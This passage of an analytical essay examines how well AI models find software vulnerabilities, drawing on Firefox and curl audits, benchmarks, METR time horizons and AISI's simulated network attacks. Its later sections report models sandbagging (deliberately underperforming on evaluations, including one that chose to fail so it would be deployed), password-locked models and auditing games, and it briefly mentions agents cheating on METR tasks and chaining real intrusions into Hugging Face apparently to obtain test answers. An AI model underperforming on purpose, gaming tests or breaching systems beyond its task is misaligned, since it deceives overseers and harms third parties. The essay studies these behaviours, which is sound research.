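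This doesn't contradict Mozilla's claim, which was about kinds of flaw. A model that can find every kind can still miss particular examples, as the repeated runs of Heelan's experiment showed. Dustin Childs, who works for the organiser, said that researchers were still finding bugs that AI code reviews had missed, but that contestants had also used AI to find bugs and write their entries.

*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that contestants found 47 previously unknown flaws in total. In one of the most valuable entries, Orange Tsai combined four logic errors to escape the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser. It is unclear how many of the 47 were in products that a strong model had already audited.

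*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, most of them found with AI. Outsiders, who may have used AI too, reported 41. Mozilla found the other 382 itself, all but about 37 of them with AI models. Its staff helped choose which files and functions the models should search, so even the AI finds depended partly on human judgement. Mozilla said it had not yet found all the old bugs in Firefox.

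The logs also show agents trying routes that people had discovered. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering basic objects that its privileged code relied on, so Mozilla had locked those objects. The agents tried this approach many times and failed. A count of successful exploits would leave out these attempts.

### Curl: one machine finds what another missed

Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. By May 2026, AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) writes that someone scanned its 178,000 lines of code with the AI model Mythos. The model flagged five vulnerabilities, and the curl team accepted one of them, as low severity.

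The next release of curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities, including one that was 25 years old. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* credits their discovery to a community effort that followed the Mythos scan. So Mythos had missed most of them, but AI may still have helped find them. AISLE, a company that sells AI security audits, says its system found six new curl vulnerabilities that June, including the oldest on record.

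On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's Codex Security had returned an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that AISLE's system then produced 29 reports within days. The curl team accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Fort works for AISLE, but Stenberg had published the empty results beforehand, and the curl team decided which reports were valid. The tools from two leading AI companies had therefore missed at least six flaws that another AI system could find.

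In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong. Some of the five may have been in code written since August, and the service may have used a different model.

Curl's vulnerability reports are no longer evidence of what people find without AI. Stenberg says the project received hundreds of them in recent months, all involving AI to some extent. If a researcher finds a flaw after an AI audit, that may show only that the researcher used a different model, gave it better instructions or let it run for longer.

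### Flaws that eight current models missed

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 265 flaws in major software, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Each model, acting as an agent, saw the original code change, usually the one that introduced the flaw, and had to explain what was wrong. Developers had accepted all these changes, so human review had missed every flaw at that stage.

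The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. Together they found 242 and missed 23. The best four models each found about three quarters, and the other four each found at least 32.5%. If their misses had been independent, the number that all eight missed would have been at most about

265 × 0.25⁴ × 0.675⁴ ≈ 0.2.

The actual number was about a hundred times higher, so some flaws are much harder than others for all these models. The test could only include known flaws, so all 23 had already been found. But developers fixed these flaws between January 2025 and June 2026, when AI tools were already reporting many bugs, so a machine may have found some of the 23.

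In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. In one example, a program called Wasmtime had started to expect a different kind of table number, but part of its code still supplied the old kind. A warning that the number might be too large earned no credit, even if it pointed to the right line.

### Is the remaining advantage in application-specific logic?

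Kara Sprague runs HackerOne, a company through which organisations pay outside researchers to report flaws. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), she says people are still better than AI at finding flaws that depend on how a business works. Her examples include a refund process open to abuse, an approval that someone can bypass, and several harmless-looking features that together let an attacker take over an account.

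There is good reason to expect people to still find exploits that machines miss. A memory error is a flaw in almost any program, but refunding a customer who keeps the goods may be a flaw or a deliberate policy, and the code may not show which. An agent has to work out what the business intended before it can recognise this kind of flaw.

Sprague's evidence is weaker than her argument. In HackerOne's survey, 72% of researchers named business-logic flaws as their fastest-growing category. This may mean that machines miss these flaws, or only that researchers have moved away from simpler bugs that machines now find first. HackerOne also makes money from human researchers, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Sprague would not predict how long human researchers will keep their advantage.

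In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, Sprague (2026) also argues for variety, warning that researchers who all use the same leading models will share the same blind spots. The 23 flaws that eight models missed support this, as does the small overlap in what the ten professionals at Stanford found. But AISLE's findings in curl suggest that a different AI system can also provide some of that variety.

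Tests on known application-specific flaws give mixed results. The best model found 69% of the Airbnb flaws, many of which concerned access rights, but the best agent found fewer than half of the flaws in smart contracts, whose rules differ by project.

The flaws ARTEMIS missed don't fit the business-logic explanation well, because open mail servers, SQL injection, stored scripts and missing passwords are all textbook flaws. ARTEMIS seems to have missed them because it moved on too early or struggled with an interface, and better scaffolds and models could fix both problems. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from hacking contests. Teams of agents solved far more challenges than people overall, but people kept an advantage in reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. Two of the agents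 failed at the web challenges largely because their scaffolds could not keep a web session going.

*Rising From the Ashes* (2026) gives a reason to expect the gap to narrow further. Attacks on complex software often need a team of specialists, because few people are expert in browsers, operating systems and cryptography at once. A single AI system can cover all three and connect a weakness in one with a weakness in another.

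Mozilla points out that even a small remaining gap between what people and the defender's machines can find would matter, because an attacker can spend months of expert work on a single bug, and a bug the machines cannot find is worth that effort. Closing the gap would remove this advantage only if defenders' searches found the particular flaws in their software. The Firefox exploit that appeared weeks after the audit shows that being able to find every kind of flaw isn't enough.

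## Does weak long-horizon planning limit the search?

An attacker who spends months on one bug has to remember which ideas have failed, and may then have to complete a long series of steps in order. Language models have a reputation for doing both badly. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps. If that is still true, agents should tend to miss the exploits that take people longest.

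This argument combines two abilities that don't always go together. To check 500 files for flaws, an agent has to sustain coverage by keeping track of what it has tried, dropping ideas that aren't working and carrying on after its first success. Breaking into a company's network requires chaining steps, because the agent can't use an administrator's password until it has obtained one.

Poor long-horizon planning limits coverage less than one might expect, because people can divide up the search. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't count searching ten million words for a few specific items as a long task, since many agents could each search a part. Carlini and colleagues divided their search this way by pointing each run of Mythos Preview at a different file, so no run needed a record of what the others had tried.

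Dividing the work by file is less useful for flaws that depend on how files interact. Five hundred files form 124,750 pairs and about 21 million groups of three, too many to give each its own run. An agent has to choose which combinations to examine, and to remember something odd in one file when it reads another.

### When to drop an idea

Mathematicians call this kind of choice a *bandit problem* and model it with slot machines. Suppose machine A pays out 50% of the time and machine B 60%, but the player doesn't know this. A greedy player tries each machine once and from then on plays whichever has the higher average so far. If A pays on its first try and B doesn't, which happens 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4), B's average is zero and A's will always be above zero, so the player never tries B again. The solution is to try each machine several times before judging it, or to go back occasionally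 to a neglected one.

An agent looking for exploits can also abandon ideas too early. In Heelan's experiment, o3 had about an 8% chance of finding the flaw in each run, so one failed run was almost no evidence that the flaw wasn't there. An agent that drops every idea after one failure and returns to refining whatever worked first will miss most flaws of this kind.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose what to try next in machine-learning research. The model under test read the problem, proposed an experiment, studied the results and proposed another. The same second agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, wrote all the code for every participant, so differences in programming skill had little effect. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, assigned at least two to each of the eight tasks,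 and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each.

Their main measure is the *compute multiplier*. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 10 to reach the same score, the model's multiplier is 2. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03, and o1 had 0.07. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

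Older models such as o1 behaved much like the greedy player, typically taking the first solution that worked and adjusting its settings for the rest of the run. Later models kept finding improvements for longer. In the last 10 of the 40 hours, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs improved their result on the final test, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

Fable 5.1 still had weaknesses that the best experts did not. In the strongest human attempts, experts first measured how much results varied by chance alone, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it had less protection against mistaking chance variation for progress. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through unless the code was broken.

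More thinking time may help with long-horizon planning. Jaffe and Sherburn changed the scaffold so that Claude Opus 5.0 had to write 200,000 tokens (word fragments) before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. It then often predicted results, listed conditions for stopping an experiment and read more widely. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the change may have had no effect.

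An agent also needs a record of its failures. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the software replaces older text with a summary, which may leave out why an earlier attempt failed. According to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's coding tool Codex now has an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes after older text is replaced and search earlier messages for failed attempts and test results. A plain log file could serve much of the same purpose.

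*TasteVal* is good evidence that the best models now choose experiments at least as well as experts do, at least on problems like these. It is weaker evidence about coverage, because each participant needed only one good solution. A search that found one and missed ten others would score as well as one that found all eleven. The multiplier of 2.3 also doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is instrumentally efficient. It is an average over tasks on which a model's results often differed by orders of magnitude, so the model could be well ahead on average and still do worse than an expert on some tasks.

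Models' final scores have also improved more slowly than their speed at reaching the experts' results. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final score relative to the expert's has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up.

Another language model classified 540 of the models' final solutions by originality. It put none in the top category, which requires a component that doesn't exist in the literature. None of the experts' solutions qualified either. Most of the experts' solutions (72%) combined published methods, as did most solutions from the models' better runs. This test therefore gives no reason to think that people explore more original ideas than the models do, though 40 hours of computing may be too little for either to invent much.

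### Twenty steps in a row

If each step of an exploit works 90% of the time and a single failure ruins the attempt, a 20-step exploit succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. A modest improvement on single steps can therefore look like a sudden ability to finish long tasks.

The calculation assumes that the agent never gets a second chance. Let p be the chance that a step works and d the chance that the agent notices when it hasn't. If the agent can retry each noticed failure once, the chance of getting through a step is

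p + (1 − p) × d × p.

The table shows the effect for p = 90%.

| Share of failures noticed | Chance of getting through one step | Chance of getting through 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 12% |
| Half | 94.5% | 32% |
| 90% | 98.1% | 68% |
| All | 99% | 82% |

An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time, notices every failure and retries once does as well as an agent that succeeds 99% of the time and never retries. If the first agent notices only half of its failures, allowing unlimited retries instead of one raises its chance of getting through 20 steps only from 32% to 34%, because the unnoticed failures still ruin the attempt. ARTEMIS missed a failure when it took a success code from a device as proof that it had logged in.

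Some failures prevent another attempt. A wrong password may lock the account, a bad exploit may crash the server, and either may alert someone. But an attacker who can start over needs only one complete success. If each run has a 12% chance of success, ten independent runs have a more than 70% chance of at least one success.

Real runs aren't independent, however. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Chance played no visible part in two thirds of the tasks, though the average over all of them would look the same if the model failed at random half of the time. An agent that lacks the skill for one step in a chain won't complete the chain by taking more care or trying again. Better planning would help only if it led the agent to a route that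 avoided the step.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known measure of how agents cope with longer work. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and takes the average time of those who succeed as a measure of each task's difficulty. It then fits a curve to an agent's results on the same tasks, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

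Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. The horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent takes. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

METR published the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the leading models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

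METR's previous set of tasks stopped giving reliable results above 16 hours. It had too few long tasks. METR (2026) states that only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and that it had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Cheating could also distort the results, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The November update added much longer tasks, but these are harder to time.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to see how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If the human times were all too high or too low by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a reported horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92 hours.

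Increasing the horizon by the same factor also doesn't represent the same gain in ability at every length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared how long the tasks took humans with how hard 26 AI systems found them. Two-minute and half-hour tasks were almost equally hard for the systems, but difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

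Agents also seem to do much worse on real work than a week-long horizon would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed the company's research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By October, then, agents completed about half of tasks that take around two or three hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such figures as proof that METR's chart is badly misleading.

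Part of the gap arises because METR measures agents against the time a task takes people who are new to the project, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their projects well and need less time for the same work. METR also chooses self-contained tasks with clear rules for success, and has found that agents do worse on messier ones. Both sets of figures rose quickly in 2026, and they differ mainly in which kind of work they count.

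Some exploit searches, such as trying to crash a server, have a clear goal and a quick test of success, as METR's tasks do, but others have neither, such as deciding whether a company's refund rules are open to abuse.

### Three simulated networks

AISI has tested chaining more directly, in simulated computer networks where an agent has to get from a starting machine to a protected target. The first, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company, and an attack on it takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the results for a later version of that model and for GPT-5.5. It also reports that the later Mythos broke into Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

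AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that Zero Energy, unlike The Last Ones, has strong security controls and no planted way in. The counts for the two Astra models are from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

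| Network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

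If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard, a 30% success rate would mean getting through each step 96.3% of the time, and a 60% rate would mean 98.4%. With ten runs each, chance could easily explain the difference between three successes and six. It can't explain the change on Zero Energy so easily. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12. (An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one other run, and the counts leave it out.)

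Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which a company's Windows accounts were in three separately managed groups, for office work, administration and research. The agent started on an attacker's machine without any login details. AISI gave it no guidance beyond its goal, which was to recover the stored, scrambled form of the password for the research group's main administrator account.

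The Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier networks. Given the repair calculation, one would expect it of an agent that finishes long chains, because the agent can use experiments to check whether a step has worked before building on it. A median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

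Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which would normally make them refuse such work.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One of Windows' main protections for stored passwords was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
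- A mistake in the router's settings let the agents pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

The models also had no internet access, which probably made the attack harder. The router mistake removed the opening steps, so it matters most for the question of chaining. The agents still had to find their own way from no login details to control of the research systems, and they did so 23 times out of 23. AISI plans a version with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

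The lack of defenders limits the result in another way. Agents that repair their mistakes produce some detectable activity, and in a monitored network a failed step can end the attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that Astra succeeded in every short network-attack exercise but in only 52% of those on avoiding detection, barely above the 51% scored by the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

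Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents chained together real intrusions in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, apparently while looking for test answers. OpenAI says Astra played no part in the incident.

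### Searching without a score

We can no longer assume that an exploit is beyond AI's abilities because it takes 20 or 30 steps. That assumption still held for GPT-5.6 Sol on the hardest simulated network, and it may still hold for many cheaper models, but Haigh expects openly available models to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027. The leading models also generally move on from their first idea when a score shows that another is better.

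Two Claude models did worse when they couldn't see a score. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four *TasteVal* tasks in which the model knew that a hidden test would grade its work but not how. The compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts had worked with the score visible, so we can't tell from this experiment whether hiding it would have hurt their results as much.

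The models responded by making their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and its results on that data often predicted the final score poorly. Building a good substitute for a missing score is a separate skill, and on this evidence the newer model was better at it.

Other results support this. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.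 Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of six models did Epoch AI's own work to the standard it expects of an employee.

These tasks share a difficulty with searches for business-logic flaws, although they aren't exploit searches themselves. In both, no crash or stolen password signals success. Even for simple flaws, an agent gets no signal of full coverage, because nothing happens when it finds the last one. Agents have often stopped early in audits and penetration tests. An instruction to keep working can fix that, but they still won't know when the search is complete. The Zero Energy results count the runs that reached the password, not the routes that the models found or missed, so 23 successes out of 23 give no estimate of coverage.

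## Do tests understate what models can find?

Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. In other hacking tests, AISI has stopped agents at 50 million. With that limit, at least half of Astra's 12 successes would have counted as failures. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run cost about $50 and the median run $168. At the same price per token, the fastest run would have used about 22 million tokens. Astra would therefore still have succeeded sometimes under the 50 million limit, but it would have looked much less reliable than it was.

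When a model misses an exploit in a test, the test may have ended too early, the model may have had poor tools, or it may have failed on purpose.

### Having an ability and showing it

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it does a task well across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the ability being tested.

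The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better prompts, tools, training or more computation. Nobody can try every prompt and tool, so researchers can show that the gap is at least a certain size but not that they have closed it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites METR's finding that on some agent tasks, better elicitation made much more difference than using a newer version of the model.

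### How success grows with computation

Until late 2025, extra tokens rarely changed an agent's score on hacking tasks, because agents lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that this had changed. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used a scaffold that condensed earlier work so that the agent could keep going. Agents could solve about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Newer models gained more from the higher limit than older ones.

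Each doubling of the number of tokens added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, this model would need about 650 million tokens to succeed half the time.

At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Most of the cost of testing comes from running many tasks several times each. To choose a limit, Irregular suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high when the limit is so low that almost nothing succeeds, falls as the limit rises, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

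*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models on 71 hacking puzzles in which an agent has to recover a secret string from a computer system. At the limit of 50 million tokens, all ten were still improving by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it couldn't do the later steps, and Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off after completing most of the steps.

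Low limits do the most damage to results on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week's work billions. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the leading models' estimated time horizon on hacking tasks from about two hours to about 14. (This horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, so it isn't comparable with METR's 50% horizon.)

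Running more attempts does not make up for stopping each one too early. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. If every attempt stops at 10 million, the discovery rate p is effectively zero, and so is 1 − (1 − p)^k, however large k is. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a fixed budget among shorter attempts helped least on tasks where the agent's changes to its environment persist. Most searches for exploits are tasks like this.

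### Where more computation doesn't help

Outside hacking, the gains varied widely. The table shows how much the average score rose when McFadyen and colleagues raised the token limit above what published tests typically allow.

| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Raised to | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
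| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (bug fixing) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The typical limits on the two software benchmarks were already high, which partly explains why the gains there were small. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the study used only 12 problems and the gains differed widely between models.

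*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares attack and defence. On Cybench's hacking puzzles, agents succeeded more often with larger budgets, which gave them more time to explore and more chances to recover from errors. On BOTS v1, where agents investigate attacks by searching security logs, runs that used larger budgets did not necessarily score higher. Agents often used the extra budget for more searches after they had overlooked the crucial detail.

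More reasoning does not always come with better results. In the smart-contract tests by Peng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored eight percentage points higher at exploiting flaws on its low reasoning setting than on its highest, though the difference may be due to chance.

AISI suggests that more computation helps most when an agent can check its own work. McFadyen and colleagues found support for this on Humanity's Last Exam, where letting models submit repeatedly raised their success by 25.2 points if they learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points if they didn't. In the hacking puzzles, agents always learned whether they had succeeded. Someone auditing a company's refund rules gets no such signal, so the steep curves from hacking puzzles probably overstate how much a larger budget would help such an audit.

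A flat curve doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit, because the model might still improve with a different scaffold or a better record of what it has tried. McFadyen and colleagues chose simple methods that work on any benchmark, and they describe their results as a lower bound on what those methods can bring out.

### Older models and the OpenBSD bug

After Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, other researchers tested whether the discovery required a new model. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 an open-source scaffold and a workflow that divided the code into pieces for review. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three of its runs, and GPT-5.4 found it in none of its three. In every run, both models reproduced Mythos's findings in FreeBSD, another operating system, and Botan, an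 encryption library. They only partly reproduced the findings in FFmpeg and wolfSSL.

The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a similar test by AISLE, the company that later found six flaws in curl. GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, worked out the published OpenBSD attack in a single run and proposed essentially the fix the developers had adopted. Qwen3 32B had done well on the FreeBSD flaw but called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios".

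These tests show that some older models could recognise the flaw, but not that they would have found it in April 2026. The testers chose programs they knew contained a flaw. Anthropic's search took about a thousand runs across OpenBSD, and deciding where to look was much of the work. Vidoc Security and AISLE also sell security services built on AI, so they benefit if the scaffold matters more than the model.

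Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, provides a better comparison because it ran several models through the same scaffold. The other leading models found a fair number of the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

The developer who added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998 has also tested cheaper models. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM 5.1, in a structured workflow, needed an average of 27 million tokens per run to reach the same conclusion as Claude Sonnet, at a similar cost because GLM's tokens are cheaper. A smaller Qwen model couldn't follow the workflow at all. A good workflow can make up for some of a model's weaknesses if the model is capable enough to follow it.

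At Stanford, GPT-5 scored almost three times as many points with the ARTEMIS scaffold as with CyAgent, and the scaffold probably caused most of the difference.

### A lower bound on what?

A test measures the share of a set of known flaws that a model can be expected to find with one setup, which includes the prompt, tools, scaffold and budget. The model might find more with another reasonable setup, so the result is a lower bound on the most it can find. Engadget reports that AISI likewise describes its Zero Energy results as showing the least that the models can do.

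Measured recall can still be too high. The model's training data may have described the flaws, a lenient judge may accept wrong explanations, or a small sample may give a high result by chance. The bound also applies only to recall on the flaws tested, and coverage may be lower.

Which number matters depends on the decision. To argue that a model is too weak to help an attacker, a developer needs to know the maximum, because attackers choose their own tools and can spend more than a tester did. A company that relies on an audit needs R(e) for the audit it bought, because it doesn't benefit if the same model would have found a missed flaw with ten times the budget.

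Instrumental efficiency also depends on how the system is run. An agent that overlooks a better human strategy because it ran out of tokens is not efficient in that setup, even if it would have been with more. A miss caused by an elicitation gap therefore still counts, but it may disappear when someone changes the scaffold. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, so an upgrade can also introduce misses.

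### Models told to fail

There is strong evidence that models can sandbag, or underperform on purpose, and much weaker evidence that they do it without a push.

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues instructed models to give wrong answers wherever a right answer might provide dangerous information. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, reports that the models then gave wrong answers to questions they readily answered otherwise. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), the models' general performance did not suffer. The experiment showed that a model can score low on a dangerous-capability test despite having the capability. But the models were following an instruction, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they would choose to fail.

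*Lessons from a Chimp* also describes an experiment in which nobody told the model to fail. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research, and it learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. It scored lower than it did without that information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The model chose to fail, but the researchers had made failure the obvious way to reach the goal they gave it.

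Models that say they will underperform on a test don't always do so. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used prompts designed to make models suspect they were being tested. On programming tasks, models wrote that they would underperform and then produced correct code. The paper suggests that having to write working code makes it harder for models to carry out that intention. If so, deliberate underperformance may be less of a problem when an agent has to write a working exploit than when it answers questions about one.

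### Password-locked models

If a model hides an ability, further training might reveal it. Few natural cases of hidden abilities exist, so Greenblatt and colleagues created some. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They tried to restore the full performance without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weak model, the locked model did better than the weak model but never regained its own full performance. Reinforcement learning usually worked without good examples, as long as the researchers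 could score answers and the model's answers were reasonably good to begin with.

One example is too little to teach a model to program, so a model that can program after training on one example must already have had the ability. This reasoning weakens as the amount of training grows. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good enough examples can give a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own. If a model finds more flaws after studying 10,000 worked audits, the improvement doesn't show that it already had the skill.

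Researchers could apply this method to exploits by training a model on one or two worked examples of finding an exploit, then testing it on unrelated flaws. But they can write such examples only for exploits that people understand, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that training may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of its human teachers.

### Looking for sandbaggers without the password

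*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams, which was run mainly by AISI. The red team prepared five models. It trained two to underperform on certain tests, while the other three were honest but had distracting habits or other features that might arouse suspicion. The blue team had to work out which models had been trained to underperform.

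In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It then classified two correctly, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from random guessing.

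One of the honest models was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly weak model, padded with inactive layers to make it look bigger. The blue team expected more from a model of its apparent size and found it suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. An investigator who expects an agent to be highly capable could likewise find ordinary failures in an exploit search suspicious.

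Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. One of them underperformed only on hacking puzzles, and the blue team ran out of time to try this training on them. A later analysis found that it would have raised that model's score by about 35 percentage points. The password that turns off the sandbagging raised the score by only 13 points, so the training must have done more than that.

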